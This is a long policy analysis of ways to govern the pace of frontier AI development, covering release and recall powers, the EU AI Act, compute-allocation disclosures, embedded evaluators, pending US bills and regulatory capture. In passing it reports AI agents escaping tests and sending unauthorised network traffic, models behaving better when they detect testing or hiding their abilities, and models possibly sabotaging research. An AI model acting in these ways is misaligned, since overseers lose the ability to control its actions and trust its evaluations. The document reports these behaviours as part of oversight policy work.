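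| Recall | Keep offering a model it has already released | It removes the option after release. |

Requiring approval before release delays every model, including harmless ones. Recalling only harmful models avoids that delay, but the recall may come after the damage, and it works only if the developer still controls the model. Toh and Jain point out that a company hosting a model can monitor its use, update its safeguards or withdraw it, but can't do any of this with copies that people download. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A regulator that tests such a model before release therefore learns little about the altered versions people may use, and can't recall the model later.

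Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger models, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through hosted services that record their activity. Regulators would assess a model's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. The most worrying factor would decide the tier, so a model of modest ability that can act for long periods without supervision might be placed in the top tier. Vetting doesn't stop an approved user from sharing access or losing a password, but it lets investigators identify whose access was used and question them.

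Limits by sector are hard to enforce on the developer, which often can't tell whether a customer is drafting a contract for a client or for a law school exercise. A government could more easily enforce them on the law firms, banks and hospitals that use the model.

felipecalerof suggests the rising tax as a way to slow job losses. It rests on the assumption that more capable models tend to replace workers while weaker ones tend to assist them. If job losses turned out to follow the amount of AI use instead, he would tax all use at a flat rate, and if there were no such losses he wouldn't impose a tax at all. He admits two large problems. Capability is hard to measure for tax purposes, and customers can switch to models they run themselves. If a job costs $10 with a frontier model and $12 with a downloadable model that does it equally well, a tax above $2 only moves the job to the downloadable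 one.

### Anthropic's proposal for blocking a model

The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June and written mainly for the US federal government, proposes a law for large AI developers. It would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because of the spending test, the law could cover a well-funded company with no sales.

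These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and a separate report when they release a model that is materially more capable or less protected than earlier ones. They would also have to regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and would publish any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

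Anthropic offers options for blocking models rather than a finished rule. In the version it describes most fully, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

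The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, legislators could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders available for imminent dangers. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk.

Under that last restriction, an agency that disagreed with a company and its evaluator would be unable to act if both considered the risk acceptable and the paperwork was in order. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

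The framework mostly sets conditions on how developers behave, but it includes a reserve power to block a model's release. A developer wouldn't need permission to release a model. Evaluators would review a risk report every six months, so a model released just after one report could be on sale for months before the next review. Under the narrower draft bill that leaked in October, a court could have halted a model only over an imminent disaster.

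None of the listed remedies stops training. Developers would have to report on any substantially riskier models they use internally. Anthropic calls this use "internal deployment", so a court might read a ban on deployment as covering it, though Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the ban would.

### The European Commission's power over market access

The European Commission can already take a model off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers since 2 August. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request.

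The Commission can request risk reduction only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. The clause on restriction and recall has no such condition, only the general one that a request be necessary and appropriate. A company fighting a recall would surely argue that the harsher measure needs at least as much evidence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may also take a milder route and open a dialogue in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can then make them binding and close the case.

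So far the Commission has requested information from AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

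The Commission's language became sharper after the summer's incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press.

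Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources as saying that the European Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, though it might not decide until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The incidents are an awkward first case for a power over market access because they happened in tests, not on the market. Bloomberg notes that the AI Act has exemptions for research, although the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Withdrawing a model from European customers would punish its developer, but the developer could keep running the same tests in California. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen has said that companies shouldn't market systems they themselves call very dangerous.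 A company could follow that advice and still use such a system to build its next one.

### Whether limiting release slows development

OpenAI voluntarily restricted GPT-6 Astra through a staged release and tiered access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the release started on 3 September 2026 with a limited group of organisations, and OpenAI planned to add paying ChatGPT users and other developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

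These limits applied to customers. OpenAI's research slowed in August, but that was because the company paused training and tightened its internal controls. It had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, about a month after Astra, so the restricted release evidently hadn't delayed the next model much. One case isn't enough to determine how fast OpenAI would have moved without the restrictions, and work on the successor had probably begun before Astra came out.

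A release limit would most plausibly slow research by reducing revenue. Suppose a six-month delay costs a company a fifth of its revenue, and revenue pays for half of its compute, so the company has 10% less compute for research. If its compute would otherwise triple each year, the loss sets its research back by ln(1/0.9)/ln 3 years, or about five weeks.

The delay also frees the chips that would have served the new model. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. If it moved a third of the chips that serve customers to research, it would gain about four and a half weeks, nearly cancelling the loss. A limit that investors expect to last for years would have a larger effect, because they would pay for fewer data centres. Even then, as felipecalerof notes, lower revenue slows progress only indirectly, and a regulator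 has little control over the result.

Delaying a release can still set a developer back. Amodei thinks that holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead. But much of the lost lead may have been commercial, since Anthropic could use Mythos internally while its customers waited.

A company that delays a release also gets less data from users. Customers of its older models still supply some, but that data doesn't show what the new model gets wrong. Rivals without access to the new model can't train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. A restricted release may therefore slow the companies that copy the leader more than it slows the leader.

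Limits on release mainly widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it makes public. Frontier models have recently gained about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a six-month delay would leave the best public model about eight points behind the best internal one, which is roughly half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If AI labour doubled the pace of research, the same delay would leave a gap of 16 points.

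A wide gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they release is dangerous in itself. Legislators and independent researchers would be judging AI's risks by models much weaker than the ones companies were using, and a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could match or defend against. Making a company wait before using a new model for internal research can narrow the gap if the company releases the model during the wait.

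### The harms that release limits address

Release limits work best against harms that require many people to have access. A criminal can't use a model's hacking abilities if only vetted defenders have access to the model, unless somebody steals the weights. Release limits also give schools, courts and hospitals more time to adapt before a new model reaches them, and can slow job losses because employers can't replace workers with a model they can't buy.

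Limits on release and use do nothing about an agent that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026. They also do not stop a spy from stealing an unreleased model, a company's own managers from misusing it, or the model from sabotaging the research it works on.

Chen's stress test helps to show what slower adoption might do for workers, because it separates how fast AI improves from how fast companies adopt it. The share of automatable tasks that companies have actually automated by time *t* follows an S-shaped curve,

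*d*(*t*) = 0.8/(1 + *e*^(−*κ*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *κ* is the speed of adoption, *t*₀ is the midpoint, and 0.8 is the ceiling. Chen sets *κ* at 2 a year. Adoption then climbs from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths in 2 ln 9/*κ* years, or about 2.2. Halving *κ* would stretch this to 4.4 years.

A single delay before release only moves *t*₀, so the disruption arrives later but just as abruptly. Staged release and sector limits can lower *κ* and spread the disruption out. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years, and retraining and similar reforms take three to ten. Adoption spread over 4.4 years would therefore give a government time to start paying displaced workers, but probably not to retrain most of them.

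In the model, people spend 85% of labour income but only 15% of capital income, so demand falls as AI takes over work, which pushes companies to automate more. Without government intervention, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years if AI capability grows by 20% a year, and by 15% to 30% if capability grows by 40% a year. For comparison, American consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. When Chen drew the model's parameters at random 2,000 times, new work absorbed the displaced workers in the median case, but about 14% of the draws produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%.

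These figures only weakly support release limits. Chen's three growth scenarios all keep *κ* fixed, so they don't test slower adoption. The 15% figure for capital income exaggerates the fall in demand, because it is well below the empirical estimates of 30% to 40% that Chen cites. The evidence that such a spiral has begun is also weak. Wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but this was also true in the previous four years, and the additional slowdown could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14).

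There is a problem with the mathematics too. Chen argues that regulators could slow AI enough to stay below a threshold at which the spiral becomes explosive. Without new kinds of work, the threshold is

*f*′(1 − *βc*)/(*βc*),

where *f*′ measures how readily companies replace workers, *β* is the strength of the feedback from weak demand, and *c* is the share of labour income that people spend. Chen's own values (0.15, 0.30 and 0.85) put it at about 44% growth a year, and new work raises it further. Yet Chen describes the 40% scenario as explosive. The proof also has a sign that seems to contradict the text, since it implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable. A regulator shouldn't aim for this threshold until somebody has corrected it.

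Regardless of the threshold, slower adoption gives governments more time to respond, but this helps little if they don't use it. In Chen's simulations with 20% growth, labour's share of income stays above 40% when large transfers begin within six months. It falls by over 40% when transfers are smaller and begin after more than two years.

### Approval in aviation and medicine

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs. He wants AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models.

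Approval in aviation and medicine puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, and a company can't market a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. Anthropic's framework is weaker because a developer could release a model unless the agency found a violation.

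AI is also harder to approve than an aircraft or a drug. A certified aircraft stays much the same until its maker asks to change it, but customers can give a released model new tools and instructions every day. Unlike a drug, a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. If a company finished a new model every four months, a review of that length would leave the public with models more than 20 generations old.

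The analogy with drugs and aircraft is weakest for a model used only inside a company. Even before release, a model can write its successor's code, and it can attack another company over the internet during a test. An unapproved drug stored in a laboratory harms nobody, and a prototype aircraft doesn't help to design its successor.

Aviation and medicine regulators, however, step in before a product reaches the market. Before a company first gives an experimental drug to people in the United States, it must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, and the FDA can stop the trial during that time. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it flies. The nearest equivalent for AI would be requiring a company to get permission before it gives a new model tools or lets it work on the company's own systems. People usually cite aviation and medicine to justify control over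 release, but these industries are at least as good a precedent for control over internal use.

Amodei himself thinks the comparison to airplanes may stop fitting, perhaps relatively soon, when the most powerful systems become more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Governments restrict who may possess such material, whether or not the owner means to sell it.

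## Who sets the pace and how compliance is checked

A government gains little from the power to limit AI development if it can't tell whether companies comply. From outside, a data centre training a stronger model looks just like one answering customers' questions, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out. The evidence has to come from inside the company, either from records of what its chips did or from people who work there.

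### From job logs to an audited disclosure

The UN counts the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Larsen and Dean have worked out how companies could report their compute allocation through verified disclosures.

A company starts by logging every job on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and datasets, and links the job to any AI agent that started it and any further jobs that it started. When a customer uses a model, the log records which model it was, the amount of text and whether the results are used in training. The company also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data.

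Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move it as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They expect a chief executive and board who face such penalties to do a lot of checking themselves. That wouldn't stop executives willing to lie, or staff who hid research from their managers.

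Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. The auditor could compare a company's log with outside estimates of the total compute it uses, such as those that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. This could reveal that a large data centre was missing from the log, but not what the chips were doing.

### One ambiguous job

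One row in Larsen and Dean's sample log shows a research job with a script named evals.py and a dataset named rl-envs-v2. The names suggest that somebody was testing a model on reinforcement learning tasks. The researcher may have wanted to know whether the model cheats on these tasks, which is safety work, or which tasks would teach the next model the most.

Suppose the job used 10,000 chip-hours on chips that each count as 2.5 H100s, or 25,000 H100-hours. The classifier can't determine from the code what the results are for, so the job goes to a person, who asks the researcher. Larsen and Dean define capabilities work broadly, so the whole job counts if the results help to choose training tasks, even if the researcher also looked for cheating. The auditor can check the researcher's answer by looking for later training runs that used the best-scoring tasks. But that run might start a month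 later, after the company had published two more disclosures, so companies would need a way to correct old figures.

For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, which has 336 million H100-hours in two weeks, mislabelling this job would change the published shares by less than 0.01 percentage points. If 4% of the company's compute goes to non-capabilities research, the job has only about a 5% chance of being among the 30 randomly chosen projects that the company describes in public. The auditor still needs a rule for all jobs of this kind, because a company that labelled every test of its training tasks as safety work might shift its shares by several points.

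### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

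Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than what the companies first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

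According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says evaluators should be experts who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It says they should also see its training and safeguards and be free to publish. Anthropic withholds details of its architecture mainly because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it tries to share them when the question justifies it. But thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access hasn't fully held up in practice, because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

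Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) names three things that make bank supervision work. The bank doesn't pay the supervisor, everyone knows how a concern escalates from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Anthropic's ban on financial dependence covers part of the first point, but the company still chooses its evaluators, and they can't stop anything.

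Staffing is another difference. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and the staff rotate. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's internal documents.

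### What each method can verify

Disclosures suit limits on inputs, and evaluators suit limits that depend on a model's abilities or a company's care.

| Control | Audited compute disclosures | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on one training run | Can verify it if the log covers every chip | Can confirm what a run is for, but may not know about hidden chips |
| Cap on the share for capabilities research | Can verify it, subject to errors in classification | Can question researchers about doubtful jobs, but not about all of them |
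| Waiting period | Can show which model did which work | Can see whether researchers use the new model |
| Capability ceiling | Can't verify it, since compute is only a rough guide to ability | Can test unreleased models, unless the models hide their abilities |
| Risk ceiling | Can't verify it | Can judge safeguards and plans, but can't measure the risk |
| Limits on who may use a model | Can show use by account | Can test the public version, but METR can't see customer data |

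Without customer data, METR may also struggle to tell whether a very large customer is buying answers or secretly doing the company's research. Restrictions on architecture could be similarly hard to check. Larsen and Dean mention a possible safeguard in which companies avoid neuralese, meaning reasoning that a model carries out in numbers instead of readable words, but an evaluator who can't see the architecture would find it hard to confirm that a company had complied.

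Each method could fill some of the other's gaps. An auditor who finds an odd job in the log could ask an evaluator to talk to the researcher, and an evaluator who hears about an undeclared project could look for its compute. However, to publish the shares, Anthropic would have to reveal details of training and computing power, which it now treats as trade secrets, according to Clubic.

### Agreement among companies

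An agreement among the companies could start fastest because it wouldn't need a law, but nobody can make a company join. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Competition law is the other obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to restrict output is one of the clearest violations. Good intentions are a weak defence. An American society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck the rule down and said that arguments against competition should go to Congress.

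Each company may therefore slow down on its own, and companies may share safety research or lobby together for a law. An agreement to hold back stronger models would carry much more antitrust risk, which is why Amodei's September plan included a waiver. The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but that wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, so a secure waiver would have to come from Congress.

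A waiver is risky because executives who meet to discuss the pace of research could also discuss prices, wages and launch dates. Congress could limit the waiver to specific topics, require officials to attend, and set an expiration date. But passing such a waiver would take much of the work of legislating a limit on the pace, and a legal limit would also bind companies that refused to sign.

### What the federal government can do now

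Existing federal powers mostly concern things other than the pace of AI development. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so it might be able to punish a company that lied in a compute disclosure.

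An agency that stretched an older power to limit AI research would probably lose in court. The Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress for regulations of great economic importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A regulator therefore needs a new law to set the pace. With one, it could change a limit in weeks and hire people who understand the technology.

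Congress will be more favourable from January. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But they will need four Republican votes in the Senate to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

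### Two bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, is mostly behavioural. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by Amuse on X. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether following the framework as written would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including risk from the company's internal use of a model. The government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent.

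Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself because he doesn't think private audits are enough. Neither approach sets a pace for AI development, but an agency that reviews models would at least have staff who could administer a pacing rule. Private verifiers would need new instructions and the backing of a regulator.

The Sanders and Casar bill is far stronger. Besides its ban on superintelligence and its pause, it would create a cabinet-level Department of AI, which would have to set up rules and a review process before the pause could end. Advanced models would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article also reports that some current employees of AI companies support the bill. People who broke the ban could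 face 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

The definition of superintelligence could cause problems. The Los Angeles Times describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that this already covers the best models of 2026. The summary also includes AI capable of disempowering humanity, a criterion that is closer to the danger but much harder to test for.

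Both bills die when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to start again.

### Federal law and the states

States have gone further than Congress, and the companies prefer one set of rules. Preemption means federal law overrides state law. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which lets them add stronger protections.

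The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain broadband funds. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules and so have no force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

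*Be It Enacted* (Hyperdimensional, October 2025) argues for preemption with a compromise. States would pass no new AI laws of certain kinds for three years, but developers would have to disclose their approach to safety and existing liability law would still apply. A House draft by Obernolte and Trahan also proposed three years of preemption (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier models gain about 16 points a year on Epoch's index. At that rate, they would gain about 48 points in three years, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

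The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan released a summary of a version that would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed, but she has not yet released the full text. Amodei also wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum, but Common Dreams reported that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted an industry draft in October that would have overridden certain state laws.

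The wording affects which state pacing rules would survive. If California required compute disclosures every two weeks, the July version might have blocked the requirement as a new transparency duty. It apparently wouldn't have blocked a California cap on training, because a cap falls outside the three areas. Under a federal floor, California could keep any "more protective" rule, but someone would have to decide which rules qualify. For example, it isn't clear whether a 60-day wait with light testing would protect people more than thorough testing with no wait.

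Industry reasonably complains about conflicting state rules, which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) says are especially hard on small businesses. The CCIA also estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption. Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risk to the federal government. Under that division, a pacing rule would be federal, which makes sense because a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border and a company could avoid a state's rule by moving its research to another state.

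### Who can say no?

In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues asked who controls the speed of AI development, rather than how fast it should be. They argue that people give control away one decision at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse, rather than losing it because AI takes it. In their view, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome, and who must answer for failing to do so.

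The paper puts three questions to every developer, investor, regulator and user of frontier AI:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer to who sets the pace and how compliance is checked includes a name, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has used or tested one.

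Rosenbacke and colleagues then propose a measure for each question. Companies would record every consequential decision before acting on it, naming the person who made it and any warning they overrode. An outside supervisor, paid from a pooled fund, could halt any action on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size. Companies would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

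Suppose a company builds a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each. After two years, the company has built six models and the team has checked three. If the company had to wait for each review before training the next model, each model would take ten months, and the company would build 1.2 a year instead of three. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to state in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step can begin. They don't treat either the build time or the review time as a safety limit.

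OpenAI's experience supports their concern about time. Its engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

A company could publish its decision records and clocks next week without anyone's agreement. Later, a contract would give the supervisor the power to stop work once enough companies had signed it. A law would eventually bind the companies that hadn't signed. The contract would face the antitrust problem because competitors would be agreeing on when to hold back.

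The first step is easy partly because it wouldn't slow anyone down, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's evidence is also limited. It collects fifty older mechanisms, from juries to stock exchanges' trading halts, but examples chosen to illustrate an idea can't show that it works for AI. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. People with the power to refuse also may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

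### Six principles for a pacing rule

Suppose Congress capped capabilities research at 15% of each frontier company's compute. The cap should apply equally to everyone, but it would burden some companies more than others. A leader that already earns money from millions of customers could use the spare chips to serve them. A newcomer that uses 90% of its compute for research would have to find customers for most of its chips or leave them idle. Exempting small companies would help, but the exemption would need a clear size limit and shouldn't extend to a government's own projects.

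Companies should know in advance what will tighten or loosen the cap. American stock exchanges do this well. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, and no official has to make a decision in a panic. A similar AI rule might lower the cap to 10% when AI could do half of a company's research unaided, and restore it once monitoring caught 99 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. But a company can influence its models' test results more easily than a trader can fake the S&P 500, so the regulator would have to publish the standard but keep the tests secret.

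The cap should also be adjustable. If researchers found a method that tripled what each chip achieved, 15% of compute would do the work that 45% does now. An agency could lower the cap within weeks, while Congress has discussed the FRONTIER Act for months without passing it. The main risk of an adjustable rule, compared with a fixed one, is that the agency could also raise the cap quickly after a company lobbies it. Congress could limit this risk by letting the agency move the cap only between, say, 5% and 20%, and by requiring it to publish its reasons for each change.

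An expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence again, but it favours whoever benefits from inaction. If the cap lapsed after two years, companies would only have to delay a vote, and they could then move their chips back into research all at once. The Sanders and Casar pause has the opposite problem, because it would last until the new department had written its rules, and opponents of AI could prolong it by underfunding the department. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year just to open after Congress created it in 2010. A safer default might be a cap that rose by a few points every six months unless Congress or the agency renewed it.

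Companies also need a way to appeal. The auditor might call the ambiguous job capabilities research, which would push the company over its cap. If the job could continue during the appeal, the company would appeal every decision, but if it had to stop, an auditor's mistake could ruin months of safety work. The regulator could let the job continue but count it against the cap, then restore the compute if the company won. This wouldn't work for a model that might escape, because the harm couldn't be undone. For such cases, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

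Finally, a rule should have few downsides if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. This is one of five criteria in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress. Under the other four, a measure should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, and create no apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

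Suppose it were clear by 2029 that automated research had never caused runaway progress. Compute disclosures would have required some auditors' fees and engineering time, and would have left useful public information. The 15% cap would have delayed new models by about a year, though customers would have had more computing power in the meantime. A permanent ban on superintelligence would stay in force until Congress repealed it. The cap also does badly on the first of the other criteria, because it restricts harmless as well as dangerous capabilities research. A cap that took effect only after AI passed a dangerous threshold would do less harm if the threshold were never reached, but it would rely on the measurements that companies can most easily manipulate.

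### Capture, incumbents and political abuse

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Frontier AI seems especially prone to this, because a few rich companies have an enormous interest in every detail of the rules, while the public's interest is spread over everyone. The people who can judge a model have often worked for one of these companies or hope to. Even without bribes, an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation soon learns which criticisms might end it. OpenAI's lobbyists already support parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X.

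Self-regulation gives companies even more control, however, so capture is mainly a reason to design the regulator carefully. A government could choose the assessors itself, pay them from a levy on all companies, and make them wait before taking a job in the industry. Capture is harder to notice with behavioural rules than with a cap, because assessors make many private judgements that outsiders can't easily compare. Lobbyists can weaken a cap only by changing a public number or the definition of capabilities research behind it.

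But expressing a limit as a visible number offers only some protection against industry influence. Stigler's own evidence included state weight limits on trucks, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways.

Compliance checks could entrench incumbents even if everyone acts in good faith. If only three firms qualify to assess models and each has a nine-month queue, a new developer with a safe model could run out of money before its appointment. The established companies would then have one fewer rival, even though no official had banned the model. Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million bill is 0.1% of $20 billion in revenue but 20% of $100 million.

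The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring licensed verifiers only for very large developers and having the Government Accountability Office examine the market for assessors every year. Customers or insurers might still demand the same certificate from smaller companies. Structural rules require less paperwork, but they let newcomers catch up only if the cap is a fixed amount rather than a percentage.

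Political abuse is the most serious objection. An official who can stop a model can threaten to ruin its developer, and the threat may be enough to change what the model says about the government or whom the company hires. The company could sue, but its model might be obsolete before a court ruled. Presidents already intervene in companies without the power to halt development. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly in November before it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. A legal power to halt development would give a president much more leverage.

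The replies to this objection are to keep the agency's powers narrow and to review its decisions quickly. The law could require the agency to get a court order, give written reasons and treat similar companies alike. Emergency powers make these safeguards harder to apply, because the FRONTIER Act limits court review of provisional orders so that officials can act in time. Congress would have to decide how many days an official may stop a company before a judge examines the evidence.

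A uniform cap is harder to abuse in this way than a behavioural rule, unless the government can grant exemptions. Every company would then have a reason to please whoever granted them.

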